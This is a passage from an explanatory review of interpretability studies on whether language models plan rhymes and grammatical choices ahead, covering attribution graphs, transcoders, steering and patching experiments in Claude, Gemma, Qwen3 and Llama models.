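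Some researchers doubt that language models could search in this way. Maar and colleagues quote Kambhampati and colleagues' argument that a system that spends constant time on each token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so any look-ahead within a single token's computation has to be short. Maar and colleagues answer that a rhyme needs only simple, heuristic planning. They point out that people are poor planners in general but still plan ahead when they speak.

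To show that a language model searches, researchers would need to find representations of at least two possible next steps and of what each would lead to. They could then edit one of those outcomes without changing the steps. In the carrot couplet, for example, they might change the represented outcome of the opening "His hunger" to a line that can't rhyme. If the model then wrote a different opening, it must have been comparing where the openings lead.

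## How was Claude 3.5 Haiku shown to choose a rhyme before writing the line?

The last word of a rhyming couplet must rhyme with the first line and make sense in the second. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku meets both requirements in the carrot couplet. They used an attribution graph to find features for "rabbit", then altered those features and looked at what Haiku wrote. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), explains how to build such graphs.

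### A transcoder with 30 million features

The researchers trained a transcoder to reproduce the outputs of Haiku's MLP layers from features that are easier to interpret than neurons.

The transcoder's encoder calculates how active each feature is. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activities of that layer's features are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^\ell)$$

Each row of the matrix is one feature's direction, so the multiplication takes the dot product of every direction with the stream. JumpReLU keeps a result that is above a threshold and replaces any other with zero. The decoder then estimates the output of the MLP at layer ℓ by adding up what the active features contribute:

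$$\hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The sum includes features from earlier layers as well as from layer ℓ, so Ameisen and colleagues call this a cross-layer transcoder. Training minimises the squared difference between the estimated and real outputs, plus a penalty for using many features:

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

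Here $\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|$ is the overall size of what feature *i* writes, and λ and *c* are settings. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active features, however strong they are. Haiku's largest transcoder has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at an average token. Its estimates have a substantial normalised error of 21.7%.

With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same concept tends to reappear as a new feature in layer after layer. On a prompt that paired Zagreb with Croatia and then named Copenhagen, separate transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read but may hide real steps. Here, Copenhagen and Denmark features seemed to keep reinforcing each other across layers,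 which the cross-layer graph did not show.

### From features to a graph

Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model. By itself, it is only a rough copy. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token on 50% of test prompts. (The test left out prompts that the original model got wrong or was more than 80% sure about.)

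To study one prompt, the researchers correct the copy by adding error nodes, which supply the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's estimate. They also freeze the rescaling steps and the attention patterns, so each head gives every position the same weight as in the original run. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the copy reaches the output in the same way.

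With these parts frozen, one feature's direct effect on another is a simple product. The graph's edge from source feature *s* to target feature *t* is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activity and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. In an invented case, a source with activity 3 and connection 0.5 contributes 1.5, another with activity 2 and connection 0.4 contributes 0.8, and an error node contributes −0.3. The total is 2.0, and most of it came from the source with activity 3.

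The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it, keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. This usually removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%.

They then group related features by hand into supernodes, because single features are often narrower than the concept being studied. When Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active on all twelve. Grouping makes the graphs readable but depends on human judgment.

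For example, in the graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, and "capital" features promote features for saying the name of a capital. Both paths lead to features for saying "Austin". A shortcut that bypasses the "Texas" features also contributes.

Lindsey and colleagues checked the graph by inhibiting the "Dallas" features in Haiku. The "Texas" features became less active, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

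### From the sound of "grab it" to "rabbit"

For the couplet, the researchers traced the graph back from the final word, "rabbit", to an important group of features at the line break.

The path begins at "it", the last word of "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features at that word activate features for rhyming with sounds like "eet", "it" and "et". The rhyming features activate features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". Other features promote words with an "ab" sound, which matches "grab". The "rabbit" features at the line break then promote features for saying "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

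Haiku therefore had two candidates ready before it wrote the line. By default, the graph includes only active features, so it can't show whether Haiku also suppressed other candidates.

The graph also can't explain why Haiku's attention heads retrieve information from the line break, because the frozen attention patterns show only that information moved from one position to another. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this makes the graph almost useless. If a text has mentioned "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt", the graph for the next word shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not how the model located it.

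### Suppressing "rabbit" and injecting "green"

The graph only suggests that the features at the line break matter, so the researchers changed them in Haiku itself. They suppressed the features for planned words and rhyme sounds, and injected features for other words and sounds. These changes strongly affected the probability of the final word. In this test, they kept the rest of the second line as Haiku had originally written it, so the effect could not have come from different words in between.

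In these experiments, inhibiting a feature means setting it to a negative multiple of its original activity, which is a stronger intervention than ablation, or setting it to zero. A negative value pushes against "rabbit" as well as removing support for it, so the test may exaggerate how much Haiku normally relies on the feature. There is still a reasonable case for using negative values, since the transcoder captures only part of what Haiku stores, and setting its features to zero could leave the rest in place.

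To find where the planned word matters, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at one token at a time. The edit affected the final word only when they made it at the line break. This is strong evidence that the model plans the rhyme there.

Frozen attention patterns could have made the result look cleaner than it is. Ameisen and colleagues freeze these patterns in their interventions as well as in their graphs. If the couplet experiment did the same, the heads that carry the planned word would have kept attending to the line break, and a "green" feature elsewhere could not have changed where they attended. The experiment would still show where Haiku retrieves the word from in this couplet, but not that it would ignore a planned word stored elsewhere.

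### How the line leads up to the word

The evidence so far is for forward planning. To look for backward planning, the researchers made a second graph, for the word "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It included the same "rabbit" features, active at the line break. These features promoted others that usually come before comparisons such as "like a", and so helped to produce a phrase that could lead to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku used a different transition that suited "habit".

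Haiku also rewrote the whole second line after each edit, with 500 samples per experiment. It changed the structure of the line so that it ended in a word that matched the edit.

In the broadest test, the researchers injected the "rabbit" or "green" feature into each of 25 randomly chosen poems, and Haiku ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and Haiku originally followed it with a line ending in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". With "rabbit", the line ended in "the path of a lone white rabbit".

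Neither word rhymes with "light", so the sound of the first line can't explain why Haiku wrote them, and merely disturbing the model would rarely produce the chosen word. The meadow also suggests that Haiku planned backward from "green", because it gives the word something to describe.

Some successes are less convincing. After a first line about a bot named Claude, injecting "green" produced "who tried to be helpful and green", in which nothing leads up to the last word. The published list of successes also includes "Soft and slow like a timid hare", produced by injecting "rabbit". If that line counted towards the 70%, the figure isn't strictly the rate at which lines ended with the exact word injected. The line also suggests that the feature represents the animal and not just the word.

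Lindsey and colleagues found the "green" feature in another poem, where it acted as a planned word, but it also responds to "green" in many other contexts, including misspellings. Injecting it may therefore give later layers only the information that the word "green" is present at the line break. Haiku still has to treat a word in that position as the ending of the next line, and in most cases it did.

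### What the interventions can confirm

Some of the agreement between a graph and the experiments that test it is guaranteed by the method. When the researchers change a feature, they choose an intervention layer and hold the MLP outputs up to that layer at their original values, apart from the change itself. If they suppress a rhyme feature up to layer 10, for example, a "rabbit" feature in layer 8 must fall by exactly the direct effect the graph predicts, because both are calculated with the same values held fixed. This match would occur even if Haiku normally worked differently.

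A feature in layer 15 could respond differently from the prediction, because mechanisms missing from the graph might outweigh the effect or a chain of several steps in the graph might not exist in Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues therefore consider effects on the model's output to be the most important check. In the couplet, the final word and the words leading up to it changed, and those changes don't depend on how the researchers labelled the features further along the path.

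The evidence for planning is therefore stronger than the evidence for every arrow in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the corrected copy and the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The researchers also usually tried several intervention layers and used the one with the largest effect. This is a sensible way to test whether a feature can affect the output, but it doesn't measure the feature's typical effect.

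Injected features may also be stronger than natural ones. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues had to set the synonym features to six times their activity on a real synonym prompt to make Haiku give a synonym instead of an antonym.

### How often does Haiku plan a rhyme?

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may have missed the features in the other poems, or that Haiku may not always plan. The 70% success rate measures how often Haiku ends the line with a word that the researchers inserted at the line break. A model that usually improvised could also do this, so the rate doesn't help decide between the two explanations.

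The researchers found their graphs satisfying as explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes from a sample they call biased. They say these cases prove that particular mechanisms exist, but they can't guarantee that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere. They mostly ran the interventions after a graph had looked interesting, although they fixed the feature labels and groups before measuring the results.

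The analysis fails on some prompts because the transcoder doesn't represent them well. For an obfuscated request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes. These have no incoming edges, so the researchers couldn't trace Haiku's refusal back to its source. An error node would also hide a planned word that the transcoder had missed, so the absence of a "rabbit" feature in a graph is weak evidence that Haiku hadn't planned the word "rabbit".

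### "Fight" and "light" in a newer Claude

Later work by Anthropic found a planned rhyme in Claude Sonnet 4.5 without using a transcoder to look for it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read activations with a method they call the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change to an activation would affect the residual stream near the output, at the same position and at every later one. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts:

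$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer ℓ and position *t*. Multiplying an activation by this matrix and then applying the model's usual conversion from residual stream to token scores gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output. Because the average includes later positions, the list can contain a word the model won't output for some time. Unlike training a probe, this method doesn't require anyone to supply the correct answers.

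The couplet began "The soldier marched into the night", and Sonnet completed it with "Prepared to face the coming fight". At the start of the second line, the lens already gave "fight" as the planned rhyme. The researchers then measured how much of the "fight" and "light" directions each activation contained and swapped the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, an activation with 5 units of "fight" and 1 of "light" would end up with 1 unit of "fight" and 5 of "light". After the swap, Sonnet ended the line with "morning light".

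In this set of experiments, the researchers made swaps at every token position, including those just before the output. A swap there could turn "fight" into "light" directly, whether or not Sonnet had planned either word. The change from "coming" to "morning" is harder to explain this way, because "morning" wasn't one of the swapped words. The new rhyme evidently influenced the word before it, as backward planning requires. The one-token-at-a-time test showed that Haiku stores the rhyme at the line break, but this experiment doesn't show the same for Sonnet, because the swaps weren't limited to that position.

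Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also compared their Jacobian lens with two older methods on a set of poems, at a point where the next token was only a line break. The Jacobian lens recovered the planned words considerably more often than the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into token scores to an earlier layer without correcting for the layers in between. The tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's next token, recovered almost none of them, and on one poem it returned only whitespace. A method built to predict the next token can miss a word planned for later, so failing to find a plan with such a method doesn't show that there is none.

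A broader experiment removed the ten most active lens directions at each position in Sonnet 4.5, except those for words it was likely to say next. The model then wrote sonnets much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5, but did almost as well as before on tasks such as sentiment classification. Writing verse therefore seems to depend on such representations, though the experiment didn't test planned rhymes separately.

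Sonnet handles the character count that Claude models use for line breaks differently from a planned rhyme. When Sonnet continued wrapped text, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't change where the line broke. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the same swap changed the answer. Sonnet can use a count without representing it as something it might say, whereas it already represented "fight" as a word when it began the line.

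The lens covers only single-token words, so it would miss a planned rhyme that the model writes as two tokens. The soldier couplet is only one example, so we can't infer from it how often newer Claude models plan.

### What outsiders can check

Outside researchers don't have the weights of these Claude models, so they can't repeat the interventions or try them on other poems. They can explore Anthropic's interactive graphs, but those cover only the prompts its researchers chose. A second study found planned words in another model using a different method, which makes it less likely that the Haiku result is an artifact of the transcoder, but both studies came from Anthropic.

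In May 2025, Anthropic released a library for making attribution graphs of open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Members of its fellowship programme led the project with Decode Research, and the website Neuronpedia hosts an interface for the graphs. Neuronpedia has since published replications and extensions of the method by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also released code for their lens. With these tools, outsiders can look for planned rhymes in open models, where anyone can repeat the interventions.

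## Do other models plan their rhymes?

Studies of open models have reached apparently incompatible conclusions. Maar and colleagues concluded that even models with 1 billion parameters plan their rhymes. Hanna and Ameisen found little planning in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, found that only one of fourteen models relies on a rhyme stored at the line break. Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the carrot line from the Haiku study and concluded that the model improvised.

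The studies' measurements conflict less than their conclusions do. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in where the researchers intervened and how they tested whether the second line leads up to its rhyme.

### Steering at the last word

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. For nearly every size, they tested both the base version and the version trained to follow instructions. They chose ten rhyme families, or sets of words that rhyme, such as "king" and "ring". For each family, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines and kept 20 for testing. Each model wrote 50 second lines for every test line, or 1,000 couplets per family. They then repeated this while steering the model from one rhyme family to another, for 20 pairs of families.

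Adding the vector at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Most models then rhymed with the new family about as often as they normally rhymed with the original one. The exceptions included the base versions of Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, which didn't rhyme well even without the vector. For the most capable models, a vector computed from a single pair of lines could be enough to change the rhyme.

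Steering Gemma-2-9B towards a different rhyme also changed the words before the rhyme. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", the model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Between 51% and 72% of the rhyming words, depending on the model family, were single tokens. This is evidence against the possibility that the vector only swapped one token for another, which could have happened if all the words in a rhyme family ended in the same token. The results also stayed much the same when the researchers kept only first lines whose last word was a single token in every model.

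The more serious problem is that the activation was altered at "wing" itself. A model has to represent something about the sound of "wing" to rhyme with it, whether or not it plans. Even if it only attends back to "wing" when the last word is due, the altered activation will lead it to write "light" instead. Replacing "wing" with "height" in the prompt would also change the rhyme, and we wouldn't take that as evidence of a plan.

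### Looking back near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger Qwen3 models look back in this way. They had Qwen3-32B write first lines on 43 topics and kept 985 of the lines. Qwen3-14B completed these with an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if a matching vowel counted, as in "craze" and "page". For "Two hearts entwined where vows take root", the 14B model wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit", while the 8B model missed the rhyme with "A love that time cannot undo".

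The researchers then made attribution graphs for up to 100 successful couplets per model, tracing back from the rhyming word. One of the 14B model's couplets was "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. About halfway through, features that respond near the end of a line of poetry became active. These caused attention heads to attend to the end of the first line, which other features mark. The heads moved features for the "-ayed" sound forward, and these eventually raised the score of "laid".

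Attribution graphs can't show why a head attends where it does, so Hanna and Ameisen tested that step by changing the features. They used couplets that the models had rhymed correctly. Suppressing the near-end features throughout the second line left fewer than 20% of the couplets rhyming, except in the smallest model, which they treat separately. Suppressing the end-of-line features in the first line had a similar effect. The text stayed fluent in both cases.

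Strengthening the near-end features early in the second line made the rhyme come more than two tokens sooner. Sometimes the model produced several rhymes in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". This is good evidence that these models normally retrieve the rhyme when the line is about to end.

Hanna and Ameisen also steered the models toward new rhymes. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for the original sound by −3 and added features from another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This meets their definition of forward planning, but a model that only looks back at the first line would respond in the same way, since its attention heads would copy the new sound instead of the old one.

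### What happens at the line break

The line break is a better place to look for a plan because it has no sound of its own. If it carries information about the rhyme, the model must have moved that information there. Ma and Rui compared the two positions in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families.

The researchers trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word that the model would write, then tested them on 200 more. To see whether the line break was especially informative, they compared the line-break probe with one at the first token of the second line. In Gemma 3, the line-break probe's advantage in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. It also had a clear advantage in the largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, but not in those with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

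The patching results are very different. Ma and Rui sampled 20 completions for each of their five pairs of first lines. The table shows how often the model took the rhyme from the other line in the pair when they replaced the activations at one position in all layers at once.

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word (%) | New rhyme after patching the line break (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53 | 2 |
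| Qwen3-14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Patching one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B showed that the last word mattered in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, at about the point where the line break started to matter. The line break's effect peaked at 63% in layer 33, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. The rate ranged from 40% to 90% across the five pairs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The difference from the other models is much clearer, because none of their intervals for the line break went above 21%.

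Ma and Rui repeated the comparison with steering vectors. Between layers 30 and 40 of Gemma-3-27B, steering at the line break produced the target rhyme in 85% to 95% of completions. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

Maar and colleagues had found much the same pattern. In their tests, steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B, and Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma-2-9B. The two studies agree about Gemma-3-27B, and both found that intervening at the last word is effective in most models. Maar and colleagues call planning universal because they accept an effect at the last word, together with changes to the words in between, as evidence of planning. Ma and Rui were looking for a plan that had moved to the line break.

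Size alone can't explain which models use the line break, because Gemma-2-9B does but the larger Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-70B don't. Ma and Rui leave open whether the cause is Gemma-3-27B's architecture or its training.

A failed patch at the line break doesn't prove that a model improvises. Every word of the second line can attend directly to the last word of the first, so a model could choose its words to suit the rhyme without storing anything at the line break. Ma and Rui's patching experiments don't test this possibility, because the prompts they list already contain the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and they scored only the final rhyme.

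### How Gemma moves the rhyme

An experiment by Maar and colleagues suggests that Gemma-3-27B can use information at the line break to rhyme even when no experimenter has inserted it. They left the activations alone but stopped the model from attending to the last word of the first line, to the line break, or to both. The model could no longer rhyme well with both blocked, but it still rhymed when only one was blocked, so either position can supply what the rhyme needs. When only the last word was blocked, that information almost certainly came from the line break.

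To find out how the rhyme reaches the line break, Ma and Rui ranked Gemma-3-27B's attention heads by how much they attend from the line break to the last word. Three heads in layers 28 and 30 gave that word at least 95% of their attention. Patching only those three at the line break had almost no effect, but patching the top five changed the rhyme in 46% of completions, which is 73% of the effect of replacing the whole residual stream at the best layer.

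Path patching, which isolates the route from the last word through those heads to the line break, raised the figure to 57%, or about 90% of the same reference. Patching random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did patching the MLPs at the line break. Adding more heads to the five lowered the figure, which fell to 32% with fifteen. These results come from only five pairs of prompts, and the interval around the 90% extends past 100%.

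Maar and colleagues studied how the end of the first line influences the words of the second in Gemma-2-9B. They found two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, that attend to the first line's last word and the line break throughout the second line. These heads affect the next word only at certain positions, usually towards the end of that line.

One of their examples begins "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick / And stood for years, enduring". The model normally continues with "every trick", but steering at the line break towards "-ain" makes it prefer "sun and rain". The researchers measured this preference as the logit of the first token of the steered ending minus that of the normal one. It was −2.6 without steering and 5.48 with it. When they removed the steering and gave only the two heads the outputs they had produced under steering, it was 4.61. The heads therefore recovered

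$$\frac{4.61 - (-2.6)}{5.48 - (-2.6)} \approx 0.89$$

of the effect. In the other three couplets they recovered 59%, 66% and 93%.

This is some of the best evidence from an open model that a rhyme affects the words before it, since "sun" isn't the rhyming word. But the researchers analysed only four couplets, and chose positions where steering had changed the predictions a lot.

### A sound or a word?

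Haiku had features for the words "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. Gemma-3-27B may store something less specific than a word. The five heads read the last word of the first line, so they could be copying only its sound.

Maar and colleagues tried to steer models between two rhyming words, "night" and "light". They computed steering vectors from a handful of couplets that strongly suggested one word or the other, and added them at the line break after "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". The probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20% in Gemma-2-9B and 50% in Gemma-3-27B, less than when they steered between rhyme families. They used only one test line and computed the vectors from few couplets, so a better vector might have worked. They suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge only in larger models.

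One feature in Gemma-2-9B fits the idea that the model stores a rhyme's sound. It responds to words that rhyme with "night", and also to the line break after a first line with that rhyme. In a sample of 100 couplets, it wasn't active at the line break after the second line, where no rhyme was due. Maar and colleagues started from a line ending in "weep" and steered the model at the line break using the difference between this feature and one for "-eep" words. The model produced an "-ight" rhyme in 832 of 1,000 completions, including "For dreams that vanished in the lonely, darkest night".

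In Llama-3.1-8B, they found a similar feature for "-ight" words, but it didn't mark the line break in the same way. This matches the steering results, in which the line break had little effect in Llama models.

### Two attempts to reproduce the Haiku result

Nainani and colleagues had the instruction-trained version of Gemma-2-2B complete the carrot couplet, and it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They found no feature that met their criteria for planning at any word before the rhyme. Features promoting "habit" mattered only immediately before the model wrote it.

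The researchers then examined the roughly 26,000 features in the circuit for "habit" by hand. One group of features responded to sounds such as "et", and another to expressions of compulsion, such as "had to grab" and "must". The researchers think the model combined sound and theme at the last moment.

The result covers one prompt, and the method could have missed a plan. The researchers' sparse autoencoders covered only the outputs of the MLP layers and were trained on the base version of the model. Their criterion also requires a feature to promote the later word itself, so a feature for the "-it" sound wouldn't necessarily qualify, even if it influenced the whole line.

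*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) followed the Haiku experiment more closely, using cross-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Gemma never rhymed when prompted with a single line, but it rhymed 78% of the time when the prompt began with a complete couplet. In the main example, the third line ended in "about" and the fourth began "And found a hidden passage", so the model only had to write the ending.

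Jacopin suppressed features for "-out" words and injected a feature for "around" at each token in turn. The probability of "around" stayed at about 5 in 100 million at every position but the last, where it jumped to 46%. In Gemma, the effect was largest at the last position for 70% of the 136 combinations of prompts and injected rhymes.

The April 2026 version of the paper presented this as a replication of Haiku's planning site. Jacopin corrected the claim in a note added in July. The injection worked at the final token of the prompt, whereas in Haiku it worked at the line break, and later experiments showed no causal effect at the line break in either small model. An injection just before the model writes the word would also work in a model that only improvises. The corrected result is therefore not evidence of planning across a line, and it fits Nainani and colleagues' conclusion.

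Jacopin also reports that steering with average differences never produced the target rhyme in Gemma-2-2B, although Maar and colleagues used the same kind of vector successfully. The two studies again added the vector at different positions, Jacopin at the final token and Maar and colleagues at the end of the first line, where every word of the second line could still attend to it.

### Does the line lead up to its rhyme?

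The hardest disagreement to resolve is about backward planning. Maar and colleagues found evidence of it in every model they tested, including Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Hanna and Ameisen tested the same two sizes and found little evidence of it, so the choice of models can't explain the disagreement.

In a regeneration test, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new ending. Given only "And stood for years, enduring every", the model has no sign that it should rhyme with "brick". If it still tends to write "trick", the remaining words must make that ending more likely. They used the average frequency of the other rhyme families as the chance level, and all the models produced words from the original family more often than this. Lines written under steering towards a new rhyme family led to that family about as often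 as unsteered lines led to theirs.

In what we can call a licensing test, Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer the model towards the new rhyme. They then gave it either its original second line or the one it had written under steering, again without the last word. If the model had written the steered line to suit the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more easily after that line. It did about equally well with both lines.

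The first test measures whether the line makes the rhyme more likely when the model has no other information about it. The second measures how much the line adds to that likelihood when the model is already pushed towards the rhyme. Suppose a line written for another rhyme ends in an "-ight" word 4% of the time, and one written to suit "-ight" does so 12% of the time. The regeneration test would detect a threefold difference.

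The outcome of the licensing test depends on how steering works. If steering multiplies the odds of an "-ight" word by 16, the two rates become 40% and 69%, a gap that would be hard to miss. But if steering works fully in 40% of couplets and has no effect in the rest, the rate will be close to 40% with either line. The second case is plausible because Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features missed a fair number of them. The licensing result is therefore evidence against strong backward planning, but the test could have missed a weaker form.

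The regeneration test can also produce false positives. A line that follows one about the night will often be about the night too, so it may well end in "light" or "bright" even if the model wrote it without regard to the rhyme. Steering from a different rhyme family reduces this problem but may not remove it, because the "-ight" vector comes from lines that end in words like "night" and "bright" and could carry some of their meaning as well as their sound. The line "Bathed in a golden light" might then reflect a change of subject as much as preparation for a rhyme.

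Hanna and Ameisen also ran their test without steering. The model returned to the original rhyme about 60% of the time after the steered line, compared with nearly 100% after the original line. They had kept only couplets that the model had rhymed successfully, which guaranteed a score near 100% for the original lines, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the original line suited its rhyme better.

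Steering did change the words in between in the 8B and 14B models, where steered lines diverged from the originals sooner than lines resampled with some randomness. In the two smallest models, steering changed the lines no more than resampling did. So in the larger models, the rhyme features influence the second line before its last word, even though the new words don't measurably favour the new rhyme.

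The results of both tests could be correct if models adapt only the last few words. A line would pass the regeneration test if its final phrase led up to the rhyme, even if the model chose the opening without a plan. In some of Qwen3-14B's couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found a feature for saying "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". They call such features candidates for local planning, which means planning a short phrase instead of a whole line. These features appeared in only a small minority of couplets, so they might hardly affect the average score on the licensing test. The two heads in Gemma-2-9B also have most of their effect near the end of the line, although they can attend to the rhyme from the start.

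## Do models plan ahead outside verse?

A rhyme is an unusual target for planning because the first line indicates that a rhyme is due and roughly where. Ordinary prose rarely has such clear cues, but grammar sometimes makes the choice of one word depend on the next, as with "an" before "accountant".

### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen tested this with descriptions of 108 professions and 350 objects. Each prompt began with a completed example to show the format, as in "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is". A model that always wrote "a" would be right about 77% of the time, so they report recall, which for "an" is the share of prompts needing "an" where the model chose it.

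All the Qwen3 models had a recall above 0.8 for "a". The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always predicted "a", so their recall for "an" was zero. Recall for "an" rose with size in the 4B and 8B models and passed 0.8 in the 14B model.

In the 14B model's attribution graph for the accountant prompt, features for "accountant" are already active at "is". They activate features for saying a word that starts with "acc", and these activate features for saying "an". To test this on the whole dataset, Hanna and Ameisen counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at "is" and either raised the score of the expected noun or had that noun in five of the ten texts that activated it most strongly. They set these features to zero where the model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one.

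Zeroing the planning features lowered the probability of the right article and multiplying them raised it, but almost only for "an". This makes sense if "a" is the default, because the model then needs the noun only when the article should be "an". Zeroing random features also sometimes did harm, but multiplying them never helped, so the improvement from multiplying the planning features is stronger evidence. That improvement also appeared in the 4B and 8B models. When those models wrongly chose "a", they had far fewer planning features active than when they correctly chose "an".

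The "accountant" direction might simply overlap with the direction that raises the score of "an", in which case the model would need no intermediate step. Hanna and Ameisen checked this by repeating the interventions with all other features frozen, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. Zeroing the planning features then hurt the prediction less, and multiplying them made it worse as often as better. Much of their effect therefore seems to pass through the features for saying "an".

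These experiments measured only the interventions' effect on the article. In a separate test on children's stories, strengthening planning features often made the models write the planned noun, but seldom with "a" or "an" in front of it. Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning requires such features to produce both the noun and the article, but the evidence for each effect comes from a different experiment.

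### One dog left

The model may treat "an accountant" as one long word split into several tokens, in which case writing "an" involves no more planning than writing the first half of any long word. Hanna and Ameisen respond to this objection with a different task, in which the model continues "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The correct continuation is "is 1", while any larger number would need "are". A model is much less likely to have learned "is 1 dog left" as a single word.

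When small models get this task wrong, they write "there are 1 dog", so they can do the subtraction but don't use the result in time to choose the verb. The table compares this task with the article task and a Spanish one, where the model has to choose "el" or "la" before a noun such as "pulpo" (octopus).

| Choice | Prompts | Recall of the rarer form | Effect of changing the planning features |
|---|---|---|---|
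| "a" or "an" | 458 | "An": zero in the two smallest models, above 0.8 at 14B | Clear for "an" |
| "is" or "are" | 360 | "Is": poor up to 4B, perfect from 8B | Clear for "is" |
| "el" or "la" | 411 | "La": rises with size but never passes 0.6 | Little |

In Spanish, the models had few active planning features, and these often responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen suspect Qwen3 is weaker in Spanish. They also tried Chinese, where a number needs a measure word before the noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". Replacing the features for one planned noun with those for another produced the expected measure word in 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52% in the best. This is encouraging, but the test had only ten sentences.

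### An eye or a heart

Maar and colleagues looked for the same kind of planning in answers to questions. They arranged 20 nouns into 20 pairs, such as "eye" and "heart", in which one noun takes "an" and the other "a". For each noun, they used 13 questions to compute steering vectors and 5 to test them. For each pair, they also wrote 7 neutral questions that either noun could answer. They added the vector at a single token, choosing the best of three positions at the end of the question. These included the question mark, but the word before it usually worked best.

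Steering from "eye" towards "heart" made answers with "heart" more common. It also made "an" rarer and "a" more common in all 23 models. When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering towards the other still left that other noun well below its normal frequency. Maar and colleagues think the planned answer is probably spread over several positions and layers.

The vectors come from questions whose answers differ in both article and noun. A vector could therefore push the model directly towards "a", which would rule out "eye" even if the model had no plan to say "heart".

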